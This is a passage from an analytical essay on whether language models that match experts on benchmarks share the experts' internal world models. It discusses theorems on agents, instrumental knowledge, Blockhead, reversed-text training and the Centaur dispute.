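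The assumptions may be stricter than necessary. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error even though their agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observability, stochasticity and less general agents. In the earlier theorems, the agent is told which task or domain it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes this assumption and examines what an agent must hold in memory if it has only its own past observations and actions to go on.

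Even with these extensions, the theorem on general agents doesn't show that an agent has the experts' model. Richens and colleagues recover the true dynamics of the environment, and explicitly don't claim to recover the model the agent uses to choose its actions. An agent can also be optimal for every goal without knowing the direction of causation between variables that change at the same time. If infection and fever always appeared in the same time step, an agent could achieve all its goals whether its model had infection causing fever or fever causing infection, but a doctor's model has to have the right direction.

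A system can also contain a model without using it. The caretaker who has memorised enough questions and answers about a building would pass the theorem's test, because an outsider could reconstruct the floor plan by questioning him, yet he never uses a plan to produce his answers. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model. The compression argument helps here because a complex environment allows far more goals than any system could store answers to, so a system that succeeds at enough of them probably works out many of the answers. Together the two arguments make a better case for an internal model than either does alone.

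### Whether next-token prediction recovers human concepts

The theorems about agents concern models of the environment. *I Predict Therefore I Am* offers a result about human concepts, which might bring the argument closer to the experts. It starts from an assumption about how text comes about. Hidden concepts c, such as topic, language or sentiment, generate both a passage x and the token y that follows it:

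p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

The sum runs over every combination of concepts. The paper proves that a network trained to predict y from x ends up with an internal representation f(x) of roughly this form:

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

The bracket is a list of the log probabilities of every combination of concepts given the passage, A is a matrix and b is a constant. The network's activations are therefore a linear function of these log probabilities. This would explain why linear probes can often read concepts from the activations.

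The proof assumes enough data, a flexible enough network and successful training, so that the network's predictions match the true probabilities. It also assumes that the passage and the next token together leave almost no doubt about which concepts produced them. Enough tokens must have independent output vectors, and the reference tokens used in the proof must suggest similar distributions of concepts. The paper calls these conditions mild, but text often leaves much doubt about what its author had in mind.

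The formula also allows a lot of information to be lost. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have about a billion combinations, while a network's representation typically has a few thousand dimensions, so the matrix A can't preserve every possible difference between the log probabilities. The representation might keep the differences that matter to an expert, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The paper tests a consequence of the theorem using 27 concepts that distinguish pairs of words, such as male and female, singular and plural, or a country and its capital. For each concept, the researchers computed the average difference between the network's representations of the paired words, and separately trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of word apart. Each concept's classifier should line up with the difference for that concept much more than with the differences for the others. They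 found roughly this pattern in several families of models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, and again when they checked some of the models using separate halves of the data for the two steps.

Nearly every speaker has these concepts, so the result gives no direct evidence about specialists' concepts. It also doesn't show that the network has captured the relations between concepts, which an internal model needs. The paper leaves recovering causal relations to future work.

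The paper claims in its discussion that models mimic the human world model rather than the world, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. To show how much people compress what they perceive, the paper cites an estimate that their senses take in about a billion bits per second, while their behaviour conveys only about 10. The claim about models seems plausible for concepts that exist mainly in human thought, such as legal categories. But the theorem would apply equally to whatever hidden variables generated the text, and in scientific writing some of those variables are facts about the world. The label "human-interpretable" comes from how the paper sets up the problem.

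### Interpretationism

All these arguments assume that a system's performance can reveal a fact about what is inside it. Interpretationists reject this assumption for beliefs and knowledge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by attributing beliefs to it. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, can predict its moves well by supposing that it wants to win and knows that its queen is under threat. For Dennett, there is no further question about whether the program really has these states.

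Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald discuss an interpretationist view of language models, on which a model has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. An interpretationist could extend this view to expert knowledge. If "it knows that this drug slows the heart" explains a model's answers as well as it explains a cardiologist's, then the model knows it too. Matching experts across a wide enough range of situations would then be enough for knowledge, with no need to examine the model's internal workings.

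L. A. Paul replies that this approach is too coarse to separate different underlying states. "He knows the way to the back door" explains the behaviour of the caretaker and the person with the floor plan equally well, although only one of them has a plan. An interpretationist could answer that their behaviour differs once builders wall up a door, so a good explanation of everything they would do must distinguish them. That answer works for this pair, but it loses much of the appeal of relying on test scores, because a test may never include the walled-up door. It also doesn't help with two systems that would behave identically in every situation but reach their answers differently. Millière and Buckner report that philosophers broadly agree that Blockhead isn't intelligent, however good its replies are. An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour has to disagree.

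Paul's reply seems decisive for the shared-model inference, even if interpretationism is right about knowledge. The inference is about a representation inside the system, and under interpretationism we can attribute knowledge to a system without one.

### Which conclusion each argument supports

Some of the arguments support the claim that a system has an internal model, and others support the stronger claim that its model has the same structure as the experts'.

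| Argument | Strongest conclusion it supports | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Success on new questions | Some internal model | The questions are new and superficial cues can't answer them |
| Compression | Same structure, but only as a possibility | The network recovers experts' reasoning and not some cheaper way to predict their text |
| Good regulator theorem | Neither | None would be enough |
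| Richens and Everitt | Same structure | The system and the experts both adapt almost perfectly to known changes |
| Richens and colleagues | Some internal model | The system succeeds at long chains of goals and can't have memorised its choices |
| *I Predict Therefore I Am* | Some internal representation of common human concepts | Training is nearly ideal and text almost fixes the concepts behind it |
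| Interpretationism | Knowledge, with or without an internal model | Attributing knowledge explains the system's behaviour well |

None of them supports the strongest claim, that the system also uses its model by the same process as experts do.

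## The objection that the models have only instrumental knowledge

A language model might score well because it has learned to do the tasks people set, without representing what those tasks are about. Yildirim and Paul explain how this could happen in an article published as a preprint in September 2023 and in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2024. They accept that language models know things, and ask what kind of knowledge they have and how much of the world's structure it captures.

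They define instrumental knowledge as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. A model demonstrates it by producing the proposition in answer to an ordinary question, but only if it can also do a wide range of other tasks. This second condition rules out a parrot that has learned one true sentence. Worldly knowledge requires that the proposition concern real things, such as solid objects, places or people, and that the knower use a world model to grasp it. On this definition, a mathematician's knowledge of prime numbers probably isn't worldly, although she surely has an internal model of how the numbers relate. For subjects like hers, the question is whether a language model has structural knowledge of any kind.

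### Succeeding by inferring the task

Ordinary text is full of tasks that nobody has labelled. "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) tends to come just before a summary, and an English sentence next to a French one suggests translation. A network can predict such text better if it first infers the task and then predicts the words that would complete it. Yildirim and Paul suggest that language models do this, and that it explains much of their success. One way to write the idea is as a sum over the possible tasks t, where x is the text so far and y is the next token:

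p(y | x) = Σ p(t | x) p(y | x, t)

Suppose the text is "dog = chien, bird = oiseau, cat =". A model might give a probability of 0.9 to the task being translation into French and 0.1 to it being a list of related words. If it gives "chat" a probability of 0.8 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, the overall probability of "chat" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.72. The model can correctly predict "chat" from how English and French words pair up, without representing anything about cats.

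Machine translation is Yildirim and Paul's main example of instrumental knowledge with little or no worldly knowledge. Most progress in the field has come from better statistics rather than from programs that analyse what sentences mean. A language model could likewise learn how words, phrases and paragraphs correspond between two languages without connecting either to the physical world.

Translation is probably a less clear example than they suggest, because some sentences are hard to translate without knowing about the things they describe. In "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", the French word for "it" is *il*, since the noun "piano" is masculine in French. With "narrow" in place of "wide", "it" refers to the door, which is feminine, so the word becomes *elle*. A system that got such pronouns right across many unfamiliar objects would need some information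 about their sizes, or a very good substitute for it.

Yildirim and Paul also distinguish task inference from command of a language. Mahowald and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models acquire the rules and statistical patterns of language but not the knowledge of the physical and social world that people need to use language. Yildirim and Paul place instrumental knowledge somewhere between these two kinds of knowledge. They doubt that all of it comes from developers' tuning after the main training, because an untuned model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

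### A ball on a box

To illustrate the difference, Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. GPT-4 chose the ball on the box every time. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube" and asked another ten times, GPT-4 said the cube on the sphere was easier in eight of the runs.

Someone who pictured the objects would answer both questions the same way, since the picture hardly changes. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may instead have inferred that its task was to compare how plausible the two phrases were, and used patterns in which words occur together to do it. People presumably write about balls and boxes more often than about balancing spheres on cubes, so the comparison would be less accurate for spheres and cubes.

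The change of wording almost certainly made a difference, because a split this uneven would otherwise turn up less than once in a thousand such experiments. A preference for the first option can't explain the difference, because the correct option came first in both questions. It is less clear that GPT-4 had a settled wrong view about spheres and cubes. It might have been guessing, since ten tosses of a fair coin split eight to two or more unevenly about 11% of the time. All twenty answers concern one pair of questions, which is far too few to show how often GPT-4 failed in this way.

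Yildirim and Paul judged the answers by their own intuitions. That seems fine here, although the physics depends on details that the question leaves out. For example, a box would sit quite securely on a much wider ball fixed to the floor. People who answer "a ball on a box" without asking about sizes are using a rough model too.

The result is from 2023 and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the example can't show how current models would answer. A correct answer from a newer model would also be hard to interpret, because the question and the intended answer have been public for three years and may be in its training data. A useful repeat of the test would need many new pairs of objects, described in both common and uncommon words.

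A forum post, *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs minds*, objects to this way of arguing. People make mistakes in every kind of reasoning, especially when drunk or sleepy, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. The post calls counting a model's mistakes "a methodological dead-end". That may be right about a bare count, but the ball-and-box mistake is informative because the choice of word triggered it. A sleepy person who had trouble picturing the objects would do about as badly with balls as with spheres. The model's ability seems to be tied to the words if it depends on which of two near-synonyms the question uses.

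Still, the mistake doesn't show that GPT-4 had no model of solid objects. It might have had one and failed to use it for words that rarely appeared together in its training data. The mistake is much stronger evidence about how GPT-4 produced these answers than about everything it represented.

### How much structure a model has reason to learn

A world model, as Yildirim and Paul use the term, has to preserve the structure of the process that it represents. Imagine water running across a tilted tray. Let s be the exact state of the water and the tray, T(s) the state after someone tips the tray the other way, and h the mapping from any state to its representation. A model M preserves the structure of this change if:

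h(T(s)) = M(h(s))

One can tip the real tray and then represent the result, or represent the tray as it is and then apply the model. Both have to give the same representation. The representation can be very rough. If h records only which edge the water is heading for, M needs only the rule that tipping the tray the other way reverses the water's direction. That rule predicts which side of the table will get wet, but not the path the water will take.

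Worldly knowledge can therefore come in degrees, and Yildirim and Paul propose an explanation of how much a language model acquires. A detailed world model takes more computation than most tasks justify, so training should produce about as much structure as the common tasks reward. People seem to make the same trade-off. Yildirim and Paul describe a theory by Ho and colleagues that people planning a route through a maze weigh the expected value of the plan against the complexity of their mental map. This map includes only some of the walls, mainly those that affect the route.

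Colour was their main evidence that models trained on natural language recover only part of the structure. Abdou and colleagues had compared the similarities between language models' representations of colour words with the distances between the same colours in a standard map of human colour perception. The correlation was about 0.2, so one measure accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in the other. Patel and Pavlick later found that models shown a few examples from one hue generalised to the rest of the colour space, but only "more accurately than chance". Colour has a simple three-dimensional structure, and people write about it constantly. If the models recovered so little of that structure, they probably recovered even less of how objects move or how organs work.

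These studies used models from 2022 or earlier, and Yildirim and Paul expected larger models to do better. They also knew of clearer successes, including Othello-GPT, but doubted that these would carry over to ordinary text. Each of the 64 squares on an Othello board can have its own token, and the domain is small enough for a million games to cover it densely. By contrast, nobody has listed the basic parts of a heart attack or a contract dispute and given each one a token.

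The proposal about costs and rewards is plausible, but it's hard to test because it fits almost any result. If a model answers a question correctly, a rough world model may have been enough, and if it fails, the question may have needed a finer one. To get a real prediction, we would have to measure separately how fine a simulation each question needs and how common the task is in training. The two versions of the ball-and-box example describe nearly the same physical situation, so they need about the same amount of detail, but one wording is presumably much rarer. The example therefore supports the idea that GPT-4 relied on familiar phrases, but not the idea that it failed because its simulation was too rough.

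The proposal suggests that experts' internal models should be among the last things a language model learns, because specialist questions make up a small share of all text and many of them need fine distinctions. But developers can make specialist problems more common by adding them to the training, and a few such additions might make a detailed model worth learning. We therefore can't say what the trade-off predicts for a particular language model without knowing what it was trained on.

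### Paul's television remote

Paul developed the idea further in a January 2026 article in *The Journal of Neuroscience*, using a television remote as her example. Most people use a remote without trouble, but few could explain how the signal reaches the television or what happens when it does. They know which button turns up the volume because they have a reliable way to raise it.

A traditional definition of knowledge requires a belief that is true and justified. Paul adapts these conditions to instrumental knowledge. The system's state is an instrumental belief, and its reliability is the justification. On this view, a system that is reliably right is justified even if it cannot give reasons. This makes it fairly easy to credit a machine with knowledge, because we can measure how often it succeeds.

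Reliability depends on which questions one counts. GPT-4 was right about the ball and the box ten times out of ten, but if the sphere and the cube belong to the same topic, it was right at most twelve times out of twenty. Whether it had instrumental knowledge of how balls balance on boxes therefore depends on how broadly one defines the topic, and the definition of instrumental knowledge alone doesn't determine that.

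Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) meet a similar difficulty in *Defining Knowledge*, which adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". On their strictest definition, someone who knows a proposition must also believe everything that follows from it, and GPT-4 would fail that test for the ball and the box. A looser definition, taken from the philosopher J. L. Austin, requires only that a belief probably leads to correct predictions on relevant matters. This is close to instrumental knowledge. But spheres and cubes seem relevant to balls and boxes, so GPT-4 arguably fails the looser test too. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups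 preferred different definitions.

The same problem arises when a model matches human experts. An average of 81% on a set of neuroscience questions shows that the model is reliable on questions of that kind. We would also need to know how well it does when the questions look different to judge whether its knowledge of neuroscience is reliable.

For Paul, causal contact with the world also plays a role. Someone learning to use a remote presses a button and hears the volume change, whereas a language model's main training connects it to televisions only through what people have written about them. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) treats conditions about a system's history as extra requirements that one can add to an account based on either the system's internal structure or its abilities.

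Without direct contact with the world, a language model might lack worldly knowledge in a strict sense but still have the same internal model as an expert. Suppose one person draws a floor plan while walking through a house, and another copies the drawing without ever visiting. They may differ in how directly their knowledge is connected to the house, and perhaps in whether they can tell which house the plan shows. But the two plans have the same structure, and both people can use them to find a route.

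### Whether the knowledge is only instrumental

A language model that matches experts over a wide enough range of questions has instrumental knowledge more or less by definition, but a system with an internal model would have that too. A critic who rejects the inference from matching experts to sharing their internal model has to show that language models have *only* instrumental knowledge, or at least that this is as likely as their having an internal model like the experts' as well.

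An example from Chen and colleagues shows why scores can't establish whether a system has more than instrumental knowledge. One program, LOOK-UP, predicts how far an object falls by consulting a table of past observations. Another, EQUATION, uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%, because the table contains many real measurements and the formula describes an idealised fall. LOOK-UP therefore has the better claim to instrumental knowledge on that test, but only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. If the table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds but none for 2.5, LOOK-UP can't give the distance at 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. EQUATION can also predict a fall on the Moon if the value of g is changed.

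Chen and colleagues use the example to separate two views of benchmarks. On the first, a good score partly or fully constitutes understanding, while on the second it is only indirect evidence of what is inside the model. Instrumental knowledge fits the first view and structural knowledge the second. So two people can agree on every score and still disagree about what a model knows, because one is describing its abilities and the other its representations.

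Paul largely assumes that current models lack world models, rather than inferring it from their performance. That is a reasonable starting point for a paper about what instrumental knowledge is, but it makes the paper weak support for the claim that a model which matches experts doesn't share their internal model, because that claim is close to what she assumes. The earlier article with Yildirim does offer evidence, namely the sphere-and-cube answers and the weak colour correlation, but both results are old and neither concerns a task on which a model matched experts.

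Paul allows that language models could acquire world models, and in their article she and Yildirim already expected them to have some partial worldly knowledge. The difference between a language model and an expert is therefore one of degree, and it could vary greatly between subjects. A model might represent how the parts of the circulatory system connect and still answer questions about rare drug interactions from remembered phrases.

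The account does weaken the shared-model inference in another way. It describes a specific way a system could match experts without sharing their model, which makes such a match more probable than if nobody could think of one. How much more probable depends on the test. Inferring the task and drawing on familiar phrases could explain much of a system's success on questions that resemble published material, but this explanation is much less convincing for problems that have no familiar phrases to draw on.

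### The claim that language models know nothing

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) think Yildirim and Paul concede far too much. Their reply in the same journal, *LLMs don't know anything*, denies that language models have knowledge of any kind. "The map does not know the way home," they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. They argue that the people who make and use these tools have the knowledge, and that a language model is a tool in the same sense. It has no tasks of its own, and its answers count as true and relevant only by our standards.

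The comparison with a map is less damaging to the shared-model inference than it first appears, because a map mirrors the layout of a town even though it knows nothing. A map can't produce answers by itself, so a closer comparison is a satellite navigation device, which stores a map and computes routes from it. Someone who wouldn't say that the device knows the way home can still agree that it contains and uses a model of the roads. Similarly, Goddu and colleagues could be entirely right about knowledge, and a language model could still have an internal model like a cardiologist's.

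Their other argument, about whether prediction could ever produce an understanding of causes, bears more directly on what is inside the model. Someone who sees lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red, over and over, can predict that green comes after red without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing the pattern, or what would stop it. Goddu and colleagues argue that no amount of prediction can supply the notion of making something happen, which they think people develop from their own and others' goal-directed actions. They also object to the word "instrumental", which psychologists use for what an animal learns from the effects of its own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. A system that has only ever predicted text lacks this kind of knowledge, which the user of a television remote has even without a model of the circuitry.

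The argument rests on a sound statistical point. If a low barometer reading always goes with a storm, the records fit equally well whether low readings cause storms, storms cause low readings or something else causes both. The three hypotheses give different predictions only about what would happen if someone interfered, for example by forcing the needle down, and the records contain no such case.

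However, text contains many reports of interventions, such as removing a gene or giving half the patients a drug. A network that learns to predict those reports is fitting data about the effects of actions, although it performed none of them. Human experts also get much of their causal knowledge from reading about other people's experiments. Goddu and colleagues could reply that a human reader already has the concept of a cause from acting in the world, and so can understand the reports in a way that a network can't. But even if having the concept requires acting in the world, a network might still represent which things depend on which, and work out what a new intervention would do.

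*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* gives a more moderate version of the worry. It treats language models as a powerful way to pass on what people have already written, and argues that nothing in their training is designed to carry out perception, causal inference or theory formation. People can successfully pass on a practice without understanding what makes it work. Children, for example, often copy every step of a complicated action they see an adult perform, including steps that have no effect on the outcome. A language model could reproduce expert practice in the same way, with its unnecessary steps. But if representing causes makes text easier to predict, as the compression argument suggests, training could produce such representations without being designed to.

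It has also become less accurate to describe models as pure predictors. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote programs, ran them and changed course when the programs failed, so they got feedback on their actions. Goddu and colleagues would presumably answer that the agents were still carrying out other people's tasks. That may matter for whether the agents know anything, but it has little bearing on whether they could learn from the results.

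Yildirim and Paul published a response later in 2024, subtitled "new ways of characterizing and acquiring knowledge". Their original article had already suggested that instrumental knowledge may be a new kind of knowledge. If so, the objection that it differs from what rats learn by pressing levers, or that no earlier tool had it, is not a strong one. The disagreement is then partly about how broadly to use the word "knowledge". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments against attributing minds to language models and finds no conclusive case against doing so. It argues that people's everyday habit of saying that a model knows or believes something is a defeasible reason to accept the attribution, provided that knowledge and belief are understood in undemanding terms. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes of this sort to deep disagreements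 about the nature of language and cognition, which would explain why better test scores have done so little to end them.

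## The view that matching performance leaves the mechanism open

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that matching human experts on tests isn't evidence for or against a shared internal model, because many internal organisations can produce the same answers.

The standard example is the Blockhead, a machine Ned Block imagined as a counterexample to the idea that anything that converses as sensibly as a person must be intelligent. Suppose a judge and the machine have a typed conversation for an hour. People can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, and programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It can therefore reply sensibly for the whole hour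 just by searching a list.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. His argument implies that even a perfect match in behaviour doesn't guarantee any internal resemblance. But nobody could build his imagined machine, which takes its replies from a stored list of conversations. If a judge had just 100 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 20 turns, the list would need 10⁴⁰ conversations, far more than any computer could store. Someone who talks freely with a language model for an hour can safely assume that it isn't using such a list.

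On a test with fixed questions, though, a Blockhead is a practical possibility. BrainBench's main set asks for 200 choices between two abstracts, so a complete answer key takes up 200 bits, or 25 bytes, about as much as a street address. This is why the checks for leaked abstracts matter so much.

### Affirming the consequent

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin made a more general criticism in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023). Researchers often reason that a network that works as the brain does will predict data from people, so a network that predicts the data must work as the brain does. Guest and Martin point out that this affirms the consequent, a formal fallacy. Rain overnight would wet the street, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a street cleaner might have come by. Read as a deduction, the shared-model inference has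 the same form: a system with the experts' model would match the experts, this system matches them, so it has their model.

The usual reply is that the inference is probabilistic. Scientists often reason from a successful prediction to the theory behind it. Halley's comet returned in 1758, roughly when astronomers using Newton's theory expected it, and its return supported the theory even though another theory might have predicted the same thing. Similarly, a wet street makes it more probable that it rained, if street cleaners are rare.

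This reply seems right, but matching doesn't favour a shared model over a different organisation that would match the experts equally well. Suppose someone gives a probability of 20% to a system having the experts' model, 30% to it having a different organisation that would also match them, and 50% to it having one that would fail. For simplicity, suppose a match is certain in the first two cases. When the system matches, the third possibility is ruled out, and the other two rise to 40% and 60%. The probability of a shared model has doubled, so the match was evidence for it. But the odds between the shared model and the different organisation that also matches are still two to three, and further matches of the same kind won't change them.

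So the third view is correct about rival mechanisms that would match the experts just as reliably. To strengthen the case for a shared internal model, a defender has to say what those mechanisms are and find tests on which those mechanisms would do worse.

In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) think that a single model's match with human performance gives "at most, proof of possibility". Researchers learn more by comparing several architectures and training methods, or by removing parts of a model to see which ones the match depends on. The paper also warns that a good average fit can hide a failure on the contrast that an experiment was designed to measure.

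Researchers also need what Shah and colleagues call a linking hypothesis, a rule for translating a model's output into something they can compare with human behaviour. In BrainBench, for example, the option with lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. Other researchers treat a longer written chain of reasoning as equivalent to a longer human response time, although models sometimes write out reasons that had little to do with their answer. A model can fit people well under one rule and badly under another, so any claimed match depends partly on the choice of rule.

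### Training on reversed text

In a November 2024 experiment, Luo and colleagues tested a rival explanation for language models' success. They suspected that the models succeed because they can learn patterns in almost any structured input, not because they process language as people do. They trained GPT-2 models with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters on neuroscience articles, some with the text in normal order and some with it reversed. The reversed models had their own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and took BrainBench in reverse too.

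A normal model processes an abstract's background and methods first, so a false result tends to be surprising when it arrives. A reversed model processes the result first, and a false result makes the methods and background surprising instead. Either order can reveal the mismatch. In fact, the probability of a whole text of n characters can be broken down in both directions:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) = Π p(xᵢ | xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ)

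A text's probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of all its characters, whether they are predicted forwards or backwards. A perfect forward predictor would therefore assign each abstract the same probability as a perfect backward predictor, and the two would make practically the same choices on BrainBench.

Real networks are not perfect predictors, and the reversed models had higher perplexity than the normal ones at every model size, on both the held-back articles and the test abstracts. Luo and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because human languages evolved for listeners who hear them forwards. The comparison is loose, though, because perplexity is an average per token and the two tokenizers shared only about two thirds of their tokens.

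The higher perplexity didn't lower the scores, which rose with size for both kinds of model. Luo and colleagues suspect that the reversed models scored slightly higher because more of their tokenizer's tokens were neuroscience terms (27% by GPT-4's count, against 25.4% for the normal tokenizer).

The paper's title claims that the models "perform equivalently", but three model sizes are too few to establish that. With so few, the difference in accuracy (p = 0.238) would have had to be about 2.6 times as large, with the same scatter, to be statistically significant. This limitation matters less for the comparison with experts, which requires only that reversed models reach the experts' level.

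Luo and colleagues also asked whether the models and the experts found the same pairs of abstracts difficult. For each pair, they compared the share of experts who chose correctly with the size of each model's preference for the real abstract. The correlation averaged 0.13 for the normal models and 0.05 for the reversed ones. Among the models themselves, it averaged 0.69. The gap between the normal and reversed models was very consistent across the three model sizes and statistically significant (p = 0.002). Normal training therefore seems to have brought the models slightly closer to the experts' pattern of difficulty, a difference the overall scores didn't show. Both correlations with the experts are very low, partly because each pair had only about five expert judgements, which makes the expert data noisy.

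A model that reads in a different order could still have the same picture of the brain, just as someone who memorises the stops on a train line from last to first still knows the same line. The agreement between the normal and reversed models suggests that they learned much the same things from the articles, although those could be facts about brains or habits in how neuroscientists write.

### The dispute over Centaur

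Unlike the models in the reversed-text experiment, which never trained on anyone's answers to BrainBench, Centaur trained directly on people's choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model, on transcripts of psychology experiments. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the transcripts cover more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Although these participants were not experts, the dispute over Centaur is about the same inference from matching behaviour to a shared mechanism.

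Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models in all but one of the experiments. It also generalised to new cover stories, changes to the structure of a task and some entirely new kinds of task. After fine-tuning, its internal activations predicted people's brain activity slightly better than before. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

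*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* objects that Centaur was trained to match human choices, so we should expect a match whatever mechanism produces it. This is a strong objection to the results on new participants in familiar experiments. A network with enough capacity would probably have done well there whether or not it worked like a mind, so those results are little evidence either way.

The objection is weaker for tasks unlike those in the training data, and the original paper relies heavily on such tasks. It also reports a test with economic games, in which Centaur predicted the choices of either people or an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% about the agent, and the human participants in the original study had shown the same pattern. So Centaur has learned something more specific to people than how to predict any sequence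 of choices, but this result doesn't identify the mechanism either.

Much of the argument concerns a game called the two-step task. A player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens. Each alien has some chance of giving treasure, and that chance changes slowly. If a rocket makes an unusual flight to the red planet and the player finds treasure there, a player who only repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same rocket again, but a player with an internal model of the routes will switch to the other rocket because it usually flies to red. Psychologists can therefore use the choices after unusual flights to estimate how far someone relies on such a model.

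People vary widely in this respect, and Centaur's choices varied in much the same way when it played the game by itself. This similarity is better evidence than a high average fit, because the game was designed to separate two mechanisms. But Centaur had trained on choices from the same game, so it could have learned the pattern of switching without learning the routes.

*LAPITHS* tried to show that rival models could fit people's choices equally well. It gave general-purpose models written information about the game and measured how much probability they assigned to the choices people made. In the table, lower misfit is better, and the last column converts misfit into the typical probability a model assigned to the human choice.

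| System | Misfit | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with information about rewards | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1, with information about rewards | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cognitive model designed for the game | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, without the current trial's rewards | 0.669 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.1, without the current trial's rewards | 0.688 | 0.50 |
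| Tossing a coin | 0.693 | 0.50 |

The rivals appear to perform almost as well as Centaur, but the written information they received included the rewards available in the current trial, which a human player discovers only after choosing. When the researchers removed the rewards, the two models they retested did barely better than chance. Even with the rewards included, four of the five models were significantly worse than Centaur, and the researchers had to estimate the rivals' probabilities by a different method. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that other systems can match Centaur on equal terms.

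The brain-scan comparison has a similar weakness. The general-purpose models output predicted activity for 14 brain regions, and these predictions correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93. But the models' instructions included an example of such an activity pattern. *LAPITHS* acknowledges that the models may have partly reproduced the example, and concludes only that such correlations are easy to obtain.

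*LAPITHS* also argues that Centaur lacks most of the mechanisms that theories of human learning ascribe to players. It says that Centaur doesn't learn from each reward, because its parameters stay fixed during a game, and doesn't plan with a model of the routes, because the network has no explicit component for one. Neither argument is convincing. A network with fixed parameters could still keep a running estimate in its activations as the record of the game grows, and it could represent the routes there too. Finding out would require examining the activations, because neither matching behaviour nor the lack of an obvious component can settle whether a mechanism is present.

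A third argument in *LAPITHS* is better, namely that people can actively hold only about three or four items in mind, while Centaur has no comparable limit. *Centaur: A model without a theory* raises a similar objection and adds that the model behaves implausibly when someone changes an experiment in simple ways. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story on the website Kritik Bakis, one of the critics, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers, found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits. People usually recall about seven. Although no match can prove that two systems share a process, a mismatch like this can rule it out. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they share a model of some subject, since a cardiologist with a better memory would still understand the heart as a cardiologist does.

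*A model without a theory* also objects that successful prediction isn't explanation. Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they call translating Centaur into a theory "the next step for future research". They see Centaur as a tool for finding theories. In their example, people chose between two products using four experts' ratings. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert in a tie. This rule fitted people's choices much worse than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 on a standard measure of misfit. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and saw that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. When they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts, the score fell to 71.7.

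The example shows how useful Centaur can be, but it also supports the critics. A short formula and a network with 70 billion parameters fitted the same choices equally well, much as simple weighted sums of a few cues can often predict experts' judgements. The network may compute something like the formula internally, or it may do something different, and the scores are the same in either case.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

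If researchers adjust each candidate model until it fits human judgements, they may prefer the wrong one. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often this happens by comparing models when they already knew which one was right. They used 20 image-recognition networks and a public collection of 4.7 million human judgements. For each judgement, a person looked at photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out.

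Each network turns a photograph into a long list of numbers. Avitan and Golan learned a set of weights for each network that stretched and mixed these numbers until the similarities between photographs predicted people's choices as well as possible. If S is the adjusted similarity between two photographs, the probability that photograph a is the odd one out is:

p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

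For example, if a dog and a cat have a similarity of 2, a car has a similarity of 0 to both, and T is 1, the car is the odd one out with a probability of about 0.79. The constant T controls how random the choices are. People often disagree about these trials, and one person's choice matched the others' most common choice only 67.8% of the time. Avitan and Golan set T so that the networks' simulated answers were as variable as people's.

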